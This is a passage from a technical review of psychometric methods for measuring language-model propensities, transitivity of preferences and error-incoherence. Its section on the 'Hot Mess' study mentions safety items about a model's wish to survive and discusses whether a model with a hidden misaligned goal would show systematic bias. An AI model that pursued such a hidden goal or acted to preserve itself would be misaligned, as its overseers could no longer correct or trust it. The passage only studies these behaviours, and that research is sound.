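The first curve is close to zero when θ is far below the lower limit, and the second is close to zero when θ is far above the upper limit. Their product rises and then falls, with its peak halfway between the limits.

Without the factor A, the peak would be too low on narrow intervals. With a = 1, it would be 78% for limits of −2 and 2, but only 39% for limits of −0.5 and 0.5. A model with exactly the right propensity would then usually fail the second item, just because the item tolerates little deviation. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues correct this with two adjustments, where r is half the width of the interval:

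a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1
A = 1/σ(a′r)²

They use a′ in place of a, which makes both curves steeper when the interval is narrow, and A then raises the peak to exactly 100%. For limits of −2 and 2 and a = 1, the result is:

| Propensity (θ) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 or −1 | 90% |
| 2 or −2 | 54% |
| 3 or −3 | 17% |

With a = 1, the chance of passing at a limit is always between 50% and 57%, so a limit means nearly the same thing as difficulty in the ordinary formula.

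The ordinary formula is a special case of the new one. To prove this, keep b_l fixed and let b_u increase towards infinity. The half-width r also increases towards infinity, so e^(1/r) approaches 1 and a′ approaches a. Both σ(a′r) and the falling curve approach 1, which leaves

P = σ(a(θ − b_l))

This is the two-parameter formula with difficulty b_l. If the lower limit goes to minus infinity instead, only the falling curve remains, as in the example with two pots.

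### Measuring propensities

GPT-4.1 sets the limits by reading a rubric that describes levels from −3 to +3 and judging at which levels a model would still pick the right option more than half the time. The researchers then estimate each model's θ separately by maximum likelihood. Because the limits aren't calibrated on a cohort, this works even for a single model, but any mistakes in GPT-4.1's judgments carry over into θ.

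Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested ten open models from six families, plus GPT-4o and o1, on 1,412 questions. The questions covered four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about). The team used system prompts to instruct the models to behave at each level from −3 to +3. The correlation between the instructed level and the estimated θ was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but for introversion it was that high in only 4 of the 12 models.

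A correlation can be high even when the estimates change unevenly from one level to the next. GPT-4o's correlation on color was 0.96, yet its estimates at the instructed levels −1, 0 and +1 were 0.13, 0.24 and 0.17, so the mild instructions had no clear effect. At −2 and +2, the estimates were −2.32 and 2.47.

Some of the estimates without a system prompt are also doubtful. The researchers describe o1 as leaning introverted because its estimate was −0.94, but the standard error was 1.96. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had an estimate of −2.79, which is extremely risk-seeking. But when a prompt told it to have an absolute preference for the maximum possible gain, its estimate was only −0.27, so the first estimate probably doesn't reflect a stable taste for risk.

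The researchers then trained classifiers to predict which questions a model would get right. Half of the 360 questions had no answer in the accompanying passage, so a model that always answered would do badly. One classifier used ratings of 18 demands on ability, such as logical reasoning, and another used both these ratings and the limits for ultracrepidarianism. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen fail, where 0.5 is guessing.

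Including ultracrepidarianism in the classifier raised the average AUROC from 0.667 to 0.683 across nine models at three instructed levels each, with increases in 18 of the 27 cases. Adding the other three propensities didn't raise the average further. Replacing the two limits with their midpoint made predictions worse in all six versions of that comparison, by 0.009 to 0.017. This makes sense because a midpoint of zero could mean either that the propensity doesn't matter or that only a perfectly neutral model will pass.

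The researchers also used six existing benchmarks that they had not designed around a propensity, including questions from the SAT and LSAT. When they trained on five benchmarks and predicted the sixth, propensity ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of 12 models. When all six benchmarks contributed to both training and testing, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

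These gains are small but useful, and they show that propensity ratings help predict failures on new benchmarks. However, the classifiers used ratings of the questions, not the models' estimated θ, so the results don't show that a θ estimated on one test applies to another.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, need for power and Machiavellianism. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions with intended limits, and GPT-5.1 judged each question's limits without seeing the intended ones. The two sets of limits matched exactly on 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends on 83.2%. Because both models worked from the same rubrics, this agreement doesn't show that the limits are right for real models.

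The battery makes it much easier to test many propensities, but Romero and colleagues haven't yet used it to estimate any model's θ. They also designed every question to detect a bias in only one direction. An ordinary rising or falling curve is enough for such questions, so the battery can't test whether the hill shape is right.

### Locating a preference

A propensity estimate shows where a model's preference lies, but not how consistently the model acts on it. Suppose two models choose between many pairs of pots. The first picks the right pot whenever the item's upper limit is above 2 and the wrong pot whenever it is below 2. The second does the same only 70% of the time. If the limits are spread evenly around 2, both models get a θ of about 2. To distinguish them, we would need a separate slope for each model, which would serve as its choice precision (λ).

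For some consistency items, the curve would fall and then rise. The earlier item that offers $3,000 or a car in both orders is hardest for models that value a car at about $3,000, and it gets easier as their valuation moves higher or lower. Under the Bradley–Terry rule with λ = 1, the pass rate rises from 50% with no utility gap to 61% with a gap of 1 and 91% with a gap of 3. A separate estimate of how much each model values a car would show which cash amounts create near-ties for that model.

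### Testing for a single ordering

The snack choices described earlier violate a property called strong stochastic transitivity, because people chose KitKat over fruit snacks too rarely. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, this property requires that

P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C))

Chawla and colleagues tested this property on seven open models and four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks called for a judgment about which of two jokes is funnier or which of two people a runaway car should hit. The other two tasks, choosing the US city with more inhabitants and the isotope with the longer half-life, had right answers. The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

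The test statistic is the average amount by which P(A over C) falls short of the required value, counting triples that satisfy the property as zero. To estimate how much shortfall random variation alone would produce, the researchers gave each item a score equal to its average win rate, fitted a curve that converts differences in score into choice rates, and simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones. An excess remained when they analyzed each prompt and order separately.

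In these separate analyses, the median excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The 0.02-point excess is statistically significant but has almost no practical importance.

The option labels may also have contributed. Each option was labeled with a random letter and, according to the published procedure, each pair kept the same letters throughout. If a model tends to pick certain letters, this would favor an item in one pair and count against it in another, which can violate strong stochastic transitivity even if the model has a single ordering of the items.

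Chawla and colleagues conclude that no random utility model, a family that includes the Thurstonian model described earlier, can explain the violations. But they define the term narrowly, by assuming that the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Strong stochastic transitivity follows from that assumption, not from random utility in general. For example, give three options independent bell-curve utilities with different spreads:

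| Option | Average utility | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.2 | 3 |

Suppose A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 53% of the time, but A beats C only 65% of the time because C's utility varies so much. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least 92% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model also lets the spread of utility differ between options, so such violations don't refute it.

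### Estimating the number of orderings

Chawla and colleagues describe switching between orderings with a formula that allows up to five:

P(A over B) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(u_k(A) − u_k(B))]

The sum runs over the orderings, and an answer comes from ordering k with probability π_k. Within that ordering, there is a probability α_k that the model picks one of the two options with equal chance. Otherwise, it follows the Bradley–Terry rule with utilities u_k.

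The researchers convert the weights π_k into an effective number of orderings. Two orderings with equal weight count as 2, while weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. These are their estimates:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
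| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

\* The fit failed the researchers' convergence checks.

In 19 of the 28 combinations, the estimate is above 1.5. The highest estimates are less reliable because, in simulations, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

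The best evidence for several orderings is that the mixture often predicted choices on new pairs better than a single Bradley–Terry ordering. A preference for certain letters can't explain this, because random letters contain no information about new pairs. The gains were largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives. They were small or absent on jokes and city populations, even though the fits gave several orderings for most models on those topics.

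The transitivity test and the mixture fit also give different results for some models. OLMo 3 7B violated strong stochastic transitivity by a median of 7.7 percentage points more than expected on half-lives, and Gemma 4 31B by 3.3 points on moral dilemmas, yet the mixture fit found only one ordering in both cases. Failing the transitivity test therefore does not show that a model has several orderings.

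A model with several orderings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th-largest US city, 3rd in two of its orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main one. This looks like confusion about a fact, and something similar could happen in a preference test if a model misunderstands an option.

The researchers also fitted the mixture to people's answers to the moral dilemmas. One ordering, with a weight of 59%, favored children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives. These two orderings may come from different people, whereas a language model's orderings may come from different prompts, because the fit pools all four versions of the prompt and both orders. Fitting each prompt and order separately would show whether the model still switches between orderings when the prompt stays the same.

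### Tests on moral values and gambles

Wasson and colleagues tested the mixture idea differently. Besides the lenient and strict single-ranking rules described earlier, they checked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven moral principles could exactly reproduce a model's choice probabilities. For any three options, such a mixture requires that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

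The earlier example of choices that fixed rankings can't explain (90%, 90% and 60%) breaks this rule, because the left side comes to 120%.

Only 13 of the 60 sets of choices passed, compared with 36 under the lenient single-ranking rule. The 13 included 5 of the 12 sets from GPT-5.2, 5 of 12 from DeepSeek and 3 of 12 from Grok, but none from Llama 4 or Gemini. Wasson and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that the models sample from several rankings, and that one ranking usually explains the choices when they are transitive.

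The two rules can disagree in either direction:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Lenient single-ranking rule | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Pass | Fail |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | Fail | Pass |

The 47 sets that failed the mixture test can't follow a single Bradley–Terry ordering either, so failing doesn't mean that a model has one set of utilities. The Bradley–Terry rule is equivalent to drawing random utilities and ranking the options by them, so Bradley–Terry choices always pass the test. The failed sets also can't exactly follow the mixture used by Chawla and colleagues, because every part of that mixture is a Bradley–Terry ordering or a coin flip. More sets passed the lenient rule because it allows any amount of noise on each pair, as long as the majority choices fit one ranking.

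The approach builds on *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), in which ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 chose between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The researchers used five sets of five gambles and six number formats. For each version, set and format, they computed two Bayes factors, each comparing how well two hypotheses predict the data. The first compared a single ranking of the gambles with an alternative that allows any choice probabilities, and the second compared a mixture of rankings with the same alternative.

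Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture and one against a single ranking. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions rather than base models. The mixture was usually the best-supported hypothesis.

This is weak evidence that the models switched between meaningful rankings. Song and colleagues pooled both orders of each pair, so a model that always picked the first gamble would appear to choose each one 50% of the time, just as an equal mixture of all rankings predicts. Because only 5% of possible choice probabilities for five gambles fit a mixture, such a model would produce a Bayes factor of nearly 20 in favor of a mixture, compared with about 1 for a single ranking.

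### Whether the results conflict

The three studies differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Models | Questions | Pooled before the mixture test | Result for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues | Seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters | Jokes, moral dilemmas, cities, isotopes | Prompts and orders | Often predicts better than one Bradley–Terry ordering |
| Wasson and colleagues | Five widely used models without reasoning | Violations of moral principles | Nothing | Fits 13 of 60 sets |
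| Song and colleagues | Ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 | Gambles | Orders and random seeds | Usually the best-supported hypothesis |

No model appears in more than one study, and the results don't directly contradict each other. A mixture can predict choices better than one Bradley–Terry ordering and still not fit them exactly. The exact test is also very sensitive. If a model picks A over B 98% of the time, B over C 97% of the time and A over C 94% of the time, it fails by one percentage point. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly from each model's output, so there was no sampling error, and they don't report how large a mismatch they tolerated.

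Pooling probably explains some of the difference too. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed the mixture test, including Gemini, which had failed on every individual set. If all the sets pass, their average must pass, but the average can also pass when none of the sets do. The other two studies pooled answers before testing, which made a mixture easier to fit.

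To settle the question, researchers would need to give the same models the same questions and apply both methods. They should keep the prompt fixed, vary the letters used as labels, and report how far the choices are from the nearest mixture, not just whether they pass. It would also help to run the models with reasoning on, since Wasson and colleagues turned it off.

### What a single consistency score can represent

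A single score can make a model that switches between orderings look much less orderly than it is. Suppose a model ranks three options A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half, and follows each ranking perfectly. If it switches at random between questions, each answer is 50/50, and it produces cycles on 25% of triples, the same rate as a model that answers at random. If it keeps the same ranking throughout a conversation, asking all three questions in one conversation would produce no cycles. Comparing answers from separate conversations with answers from a single conversation could therefore distinguish this model from one that answers at random.

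Switching between orderings also makes it harder to give an item one difficulty for all models. An item is easy for a model if the model's orderings agree about the options and hard if they conflict, and the options on which they conflict may vary from model to model. This problem comes from variation within each model, so it could remain even if the models differed from each other on only one trait.

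If a model instead has one ordering and follows it more reliably on some pairs than on others, a single score is easier to justify. A low score would then mostly mean that the model holds its ordering weakly. But the order effects that Wasson and colleagues found suggest that the score might apply to only one way of presenting the options.

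## Comparing models at equal relative difficulty

*Utility Engineering* and similar studies give every model the same questions and plot consistency against the models' size or general capability. A question that is trivial for a large model may be at the limit of what a small one can handle, so a trend in such a plot could come from the models themselves or only from how hard they find the questions. With a common scale, researchers could plot consistency against the ability–difficulty gap, θ − b, and compare models where the gap is the same. For example, they could compare a weak model's results on questions one unit above its ability with a strong model's results on questions one unit above its own.

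The useful comparison at equal gaps depends on how the researchers calibrated the scale. If they used right-or-wrong questions, they can test whether the strong model also contradicts itself less often. If they used the consistency items, both models have the same predicted pass rate, so it is more interesting to compare how they fail. In preference tests, which options are nearly tied also varies by model, so using a single difficulty b for all models is only approximate.

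### Ability instead of model size

Models of the same size can differ a lot in ability, depending on their training. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) replaced size with estimated ability (θ). They used 6,612 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. The questions, 37,682 in total, came from ten benchmarks. Ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. They fitted a separate line for each data mixture, so two models trained with the same computation could still differ in θ.

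They also divided each benchmark into easy and hard questions, estimated ability from the easy ones alone, and predicted how performance on the hard ones would grow with training. The predictions closely matched the real curves. Abilities estimated on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, also predicted results on the harder ARC Challenge. Comparing models at equal relative difficulty requires this kind of transfer because weak and strong models are tested on different items.

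The transfer has limits. Estimated abilities correlated at 0.99 between the two ARC benchmarks. In a smaller experiment with 12 larger models, they correlated at only 0.80 between the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics contest. The approach produced no useful trend on three benchmarks, which Truong and colleagues attribute to nearly all the items having the same difficulty. They also caution that difficulties estimated in one test setup may not apply in another. The checkpoints were small and closely related, which probably made transfer easier than it would be between models from different companies.

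### Avoiding a circular comparison

A plot of consistency against θ − b is circular if both axes are calculated from the same answers. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of passing each of 20 items of difficulty 0. By luck, one passes 13 and the other 7. The Rasch formula gives ability estimates of 0.62 and −0.62, although the models are equally able. If the consistency scores come from the same 20 answers, the model with the higher estimate scores 65% and the other 35%, and the plot shows a strong trend that is entirely due to luck.

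Researchers can avoid this for θ by estimating it on a separate set of items. They can't do that for b, because it has to describe the items on the plot, but they can estimate it from other runs of the same items. With 30 answers per item, they could use ten for calibration and twenty for scoring consistency.

Using new runs removes the effect of chance but not the effect of a model's peculiarities. If a model misreads an item every time, the misreading raises the item's estimated difficulty, b, and lowers the model's consistency in every batch of runs. Estimating the difficulties for each model's curve from only the other models' results would solve this.

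### Error-incoherence and reasoning length

The closest published work is *The Hot Mess of AI*, which compares models on questions grouped by difficulty but doesn't use IRT. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Error-incoherence, as described earlier, is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between its answers. They estimated it from at least 30 answers per question on four kinds of task:

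- **Multiple choice:** MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered three times with each of ten sets of worked examples, so the variance includes the effect of the examples.
- **Coding:** 500 real software problems from SWE-bench, where unit tests check each solution.
- **Safety questions:** items about matters such as a model's wish to survive, with and without answer options.
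- **A synthetic task:** small models that the researchers trained to imitate an algorithm for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function.

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and now well behind the best.

The most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose on every task as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Questions with long reasoning were also harder, so the researchers split answers to the same question at the median length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the longer answers were considerably more incoherent. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number averaged.

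The findings on size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions into equal groups by how long the reference model, Qwen3 32B, reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions. On the synthetic task, larger models reduced bias faster than variance. The study also includes an older survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

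Grouping questions by the reference model's reasoning length gives every model the same questions, but their relative difficulty can differ between models. An "easy" question may still be hard for the smallest Qwen3 model. Sorting GPQA questions by each model's own reasoning length instead made the curves for all the Qwen3 sizes nearly coincide. This hints that relative difficulty matters more than size but doesn't establish it, because the larger models were still more accurate.

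### Objections and replies

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to the word "incoherence". Under the study's original definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent even though it almost never errs, and a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. The critique also interprets the results on model size differently, noting that larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent on four of the five groups of questions. It adds that the small models in the synthetic task failed because they lacked skill, not because they had other goals, so their bias doesn't indicate how a misaligned superintelligence would behave.

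One of the researchers replied that the name had caused a lot of confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications. Hägele and colleagues have since revised the text to use "error incoherence" and to describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They still say that incoherence rose with capability in two of three settings, the synthetic task and the survey, though the survey records only the opinions of eleven people. They also argue that a model with a hidden goal would appear biased, because it would miss the intended target in the same way each time.

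The finding on reasoning length has two other possible explanations. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. If so, longer answers would vary more because of the question, whichever model wrote them. A model may also reason for longer because it is uncertain which option to choose. Splitting the answers at the median length doesn't rule out either explanation, and Hägele and colleagues say they didn't investigate the mechanism.

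### What IRT alone predicts

Some relationship between error-incoherence and difficulty would appear even if IRT described the models perfectly. Score each answer 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so that the target is always 1. If a model passes an item with probability P, its average score is P, and under squared error

error = 1 − P
squared bias = (1 − P)²
variance = P(1 − P)

The squared bias and the variance add up to the error. Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, equals P.

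A model that passes 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9 because its failures are departures from what it usually does, while a model that passes 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.1 because it usually fails. Since the pass rate is P = σ(θ − b), error-incoherence should rise with ability and fall with difficulty. All models should have the same error-incoherence at the same gap θ − b, for example 0.27 at a gap of −1 and 0.73 at a gap of 1.

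The reported pattern is largely the opposite:

| Comparison | IRT prediction for error-incoherence | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions with longer reasoning | Falls | Rises |
| Larger models on the easiest questions | Rises | Falls |
| Larger models on the hardest questions | Rises | Level or rises |

The derivation applies directly to each SWE-bench unit test, because each test is passed or failed and Hägele and colleagues used squared error there. Error generally grew with the number of actions, so on tests of similar difficulty the formula predicts that incoherence falls as the number of actions grows, but they found that it rose.

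For multiple-choice questions, the researchers' main measure uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that an answer gives to the right option. They split the error using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. When a model answers with a single letter, the other options have a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. The researchers therefore added 10⁻¹² to each probability and rescaled.

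With this adjustment, every wrong answer adds about 27.6 to the error, so the average error is 27.6 × (1 − P). The "average answer" in this method puts nearly all its weight on the model's most common choice. If the model makes that choice in a share m of its runs, the variance is about 27.6 × (1 − m). So, unless two answers are nearly tied,

KL error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m)/(1 − P)

If the right answer is the most common one, m equals P and the result is 1. With only two possible answers, the two measures compare as follows:

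| Chance of passing (P) | Squared error | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The KL measure never falls as P rises, so it doesn't explain the conflict either. This calculation covers single-letter answers, such as Qwen3's, but in the main results the frontier models gave a probability for each option.

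Under the KL formula, a question adds to the bias only if the model's most common answer is wrong. If error-incoherence fell on the easy questions as the Qwen3 models grew, then either questions where the most common answer is wrong made up a growing share of the remaining error, or bias made up a growing share of the error on those questions, for example because the wrong answers concentrated on one option.

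### How a faulty answer key changes the picture

A wrong answer key can make error-incoherence fall as models improve. Suppose a test has 100 two-outcome items, five of which have the wrong answer marked as correct. A competent model never gives those wrong answers, and it passes each of the other 95 items with probability 0.9. Under squared error, the 95 sound items contribute 95 × 0.1 = 9.5 to the error and 95 × 0.09 = 8.55 to the variance. The faulty items contribute 5 to the error and nothing to the variance. Error-incoherence is 8.55/14.5, or 0.59.

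Now suppose a better model passes each sound item with probability 0.99. The error from the sound items drops to 0.95 and their variance to 0.94, while the faulty items still contribute 5 to the error. Error-incoherence drops to 0.94/5.95, or 0.16. The better model's errors look far more systematic only because most of them are now right answers scored as wrong.

| Chance of passing a sound item | Sound items only | With five faulty items |
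|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

With the faulty items, error-incoherence first rises with ability and then falls. Larger models would therefore be more incoherent than smaller ones on hard questions, where incoherence has not yet peaked, and less incoherent on easy ones. A single model could also be more incoherent on moderately hard questions than on very easy ones. The KL measure gives 0.66 and 0.16 in the two worked cases, but it peaks at a lower ability, where the pass rate is about 50%.

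These directions match the reported ones, but faulty keys may not be the explanation. Hägele and colleagues assume there are no wrong labels, and the text of their study doesn't settle whether there are enough to matter. A trick question that every model falls for would have the same effect as a wrong label. The synthetic task has no answer key, so faulty keys can't explain its results. To test whether they explain the others, experts could recheck the questions on which strong models repeatedly give the same "wrong" answer, then recalculate error-incoherence without the faulty questions. If error-incoherence still fell with model size on easy questions, the models would probably have real, consistent misconceptions.

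Preference tests can have faulty items even though they have no answer key. If a supposed rewording changes the meaning of a question, a careful model will answer the two versions differently and fail the item every time. The best models' failures would then look unusually systematic.

### Keeping track of the wrong answers

Pass/fail scoring discards which wrong answer a model gave, and this can reverse a trend. Compare a weak model that guesses among four options with a somewhat better one that one wrong option often attracts:

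| | Guessing model | Model with a favorite wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 25% | 30% |
| Wrong answers | 25%, 25%, 25% | 60%, 5%, 5% |
| Error-incoherence from passes and fails | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Error-incoherence from all options, squared error | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Error-incoherence from all options, KL | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The better model is more incoherent by pass/fail scoring but less incoherent by both other measures. Error-incoherence could therefore fall as models grow if they move from guesses to a shared misconception, even with a perfect answer key.

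The nominal response model, which R. Darrell Bock introduced in 1972, extends IRT to keep this information. It gives each option k its own slope a_k and intercept c_k:

P(option k) = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / Σ exp(a_j θ + c_j)

The sum runs over all the options. An option with an intermediate slope can be most popular among models of intermediate ability, as a tempting mistake often is. Researchers could use the predicted shares of all the options to calculate the expected error-incoherence at each ability, then check whether real models depart from it.

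*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) adapts this formula to language models by using their probabilities for all the options. It also gives each model parameters for how sharply it concentrates its answers, which positions it tends to choose, and how it falls back on other behavior when questions are hard, because these tendencies could otherwise distort the estimates of ability and difficulty. A more flexible formula can fit better than the nominal one, as Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg (2024) found with data from the Swedish university admission test in *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales*.

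The same approach suits consistency items. When a question is asked with its two options in both orders, a model can fail by picking the first option twice or the second option twice. A model whose failures are all of the first kind has a habit of picking the first option, while one that fails in both ways equally often may be close to indifferent between the options. A table that records every failure as 0 doesn't distinguish these two models.

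### Whether the intervals mean anything

Subtracting b from θ assumes that the step from 0 to 1 on the scale is as long as the step from 2 to 3. The choice of zero and unit doesn't matter, because changing them keeps equal gaps equal. Stretching the scale unevenly is a bigger problem because it makes equal gaps unequal. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites the argument that any transformation of the ability scores that preserves their order gives an equally valid model. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) explains this by showing that changing the ability scale and adjusting the items' response curves to match leaves every predicted probability the same.

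For example, replace θ with T = e^θ and b with B = e^b. The Rasch formula becomes

P = T / (T + B)

A model at θ = 1 facing an item at b = 0 and a model at θ = 3 facing an item at b = 2 both have a gap of 1 on the original scale. On the new scale, the gaps are 1.7 and 12.7. The new scale has a precedent in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, where Georg Rasch writes the odds of passing as a subject's factor multiplied by an item's factor.

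On both scales, however, each model has a 73% chance of passing, so it is safer to compare models at equal predicted pass rates. Under the Rasch formula, this is the same as comparing them at equal gaps, and rescaling can't affect it. Under the two-parameter formula, equal gaps give different pass rates on items with different discriminations, so the plot should use a(θ − b) or the pass rate itself. The shape of the curve still depends on the scale, so a claim that consistency falls twice as fast below an item's difficulty as above it could be true on one scale and false on another.

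Psychologists have argued for decades about whether abilities have real intervals. Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, argues that IRT gets its distances only from the assumed shape of random error. Without error, a pass would show only that ability is at least as high as the item's difficulty. The IRT formula produces distances even if ability has only an order. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) argue in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* that nobody can test this assumption by itself, but that testing an IRT model against data tests it together with the model's other assumptions.

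Michell replies that when a model fits badly, psychometricians blame the other assumptions. He prefers tests from conjoint measurement, a theory of when the order of results is enough to establish distances. One such test, double cancellation, needs three models and three items. Suppose these are their true pass rates:

| | Item x | Item y | Item z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 50% |
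| Model B | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| Model C | 55% | 40% | 20% |

Model A is best on every item and item x is easiest for every model, but no choice of abilities, difficulties and a single rising curve can produce this table. A does better on y than B does on x (80% against 75%), and B does better on z than C does on y (45% against 40%). If pass rates rose with θ − b and depended on nothing else, adding the two inequalities would show that A does better on z than C does on x. In fact, A passes z 50% of the time and C passes x 55% of the time.

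*The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) accepts that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically establish conjoint measurement, but maintains that a Rasch model could do so in principle. Language models make the question easier to study because researchers can measure each of the nine pass rates directly. They would need about 800 runs per cell for a difference of five percentage points to be twice its standard error.

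A scale with a natural zero may be easier to interpret, but choosing one doesn't show that equal steps correspond to equal differences in the models. This limitation applies to two existing proposals. Wallmark and colleagues convert ability into "bit scales", and *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) proposes a scale that runs from no mastery to full mastery.

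### One model's chances or a share of models

The derivation of error-incoherence treats P as the chance that a particular model passes when it answers again. IRT doesn't require this interpretation. Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, calls it the "stochastic subject" interpretation and contrasts it with one based on random sampling from a population.

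Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, explain the difference with an imaginary man called John, who has a 70% chance of solving "2 + 2". This could mean that John himself would get it right 70% of the time. It could also mean that 70% of people with John's intelligence always get it right and 30% never do. If each person answers only once, the pass rate is the same in both cases.

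For error-incoherence, the difference is enormous. If every model of a certain ability passes an item on 70% of its runs, their error-incoherence is 0.7. If 70% of them always pass and 30% always fail, it is 0, because each failing model fails every time. In general, if the models' own pass rates on the item have an average of P and a variance of v, then

error-incoherence = P − v/(1 − P)

For example, if half of the models pass 90% of the time and half pass 50% of the time, P is 0.7, v is 0.04 and error-incoherence is 0.57.

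Local homogeneity is the assumption that v is zero, so that the same curve describes individuals and populations. Borsboom and colleagues consider it untestable in people, because they would have to answer the same item repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers. A language model can start every run without memory of earlier runs.

Researchers could therefore calibrate the items on single answers and then have each model answer every item 200 times with the same prompts and temperature. Chance alone would give each measured pass rate a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. If models of similar ability differed by much more than this on the same item, even after allowing for errors in θ and b, local homogeneity would fail. Pass rates near 0% or 100% on most items would mean that P describes a share of models rather than any one model's chances.

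Truong and colleagues collected up to 2,500 answers per question from 12 models, calibrated the questions on the pass rates of eight models, and predicted the pass rates of the other four. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual rates. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that v is small, because a high correlation could come mostly from some questions being harder than others.

Calibrations at temperature zero are less useful for predicting variation. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated queries in the study described earlier, most models' results on one safety benchmark rarely changed. A predicted pass rate of 50% from such data would mean only that about half of the models at that ability pass the item, not that a model is inconsistent on it.

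## Adaptive testing of preference consistency

An adaptive test picks each question based on the answers so far. On benchmarks with right answers, this can cut a test from thousands of questions to a few dozen. The usual rule picks questions that the model has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. When a model chooses between two options, the same rule picks pairs that the model values almost equally. These pairs help estimate the model's utilities, but they give almost no information about how consistently its choices follow those utilities.

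### How an adaptive test works

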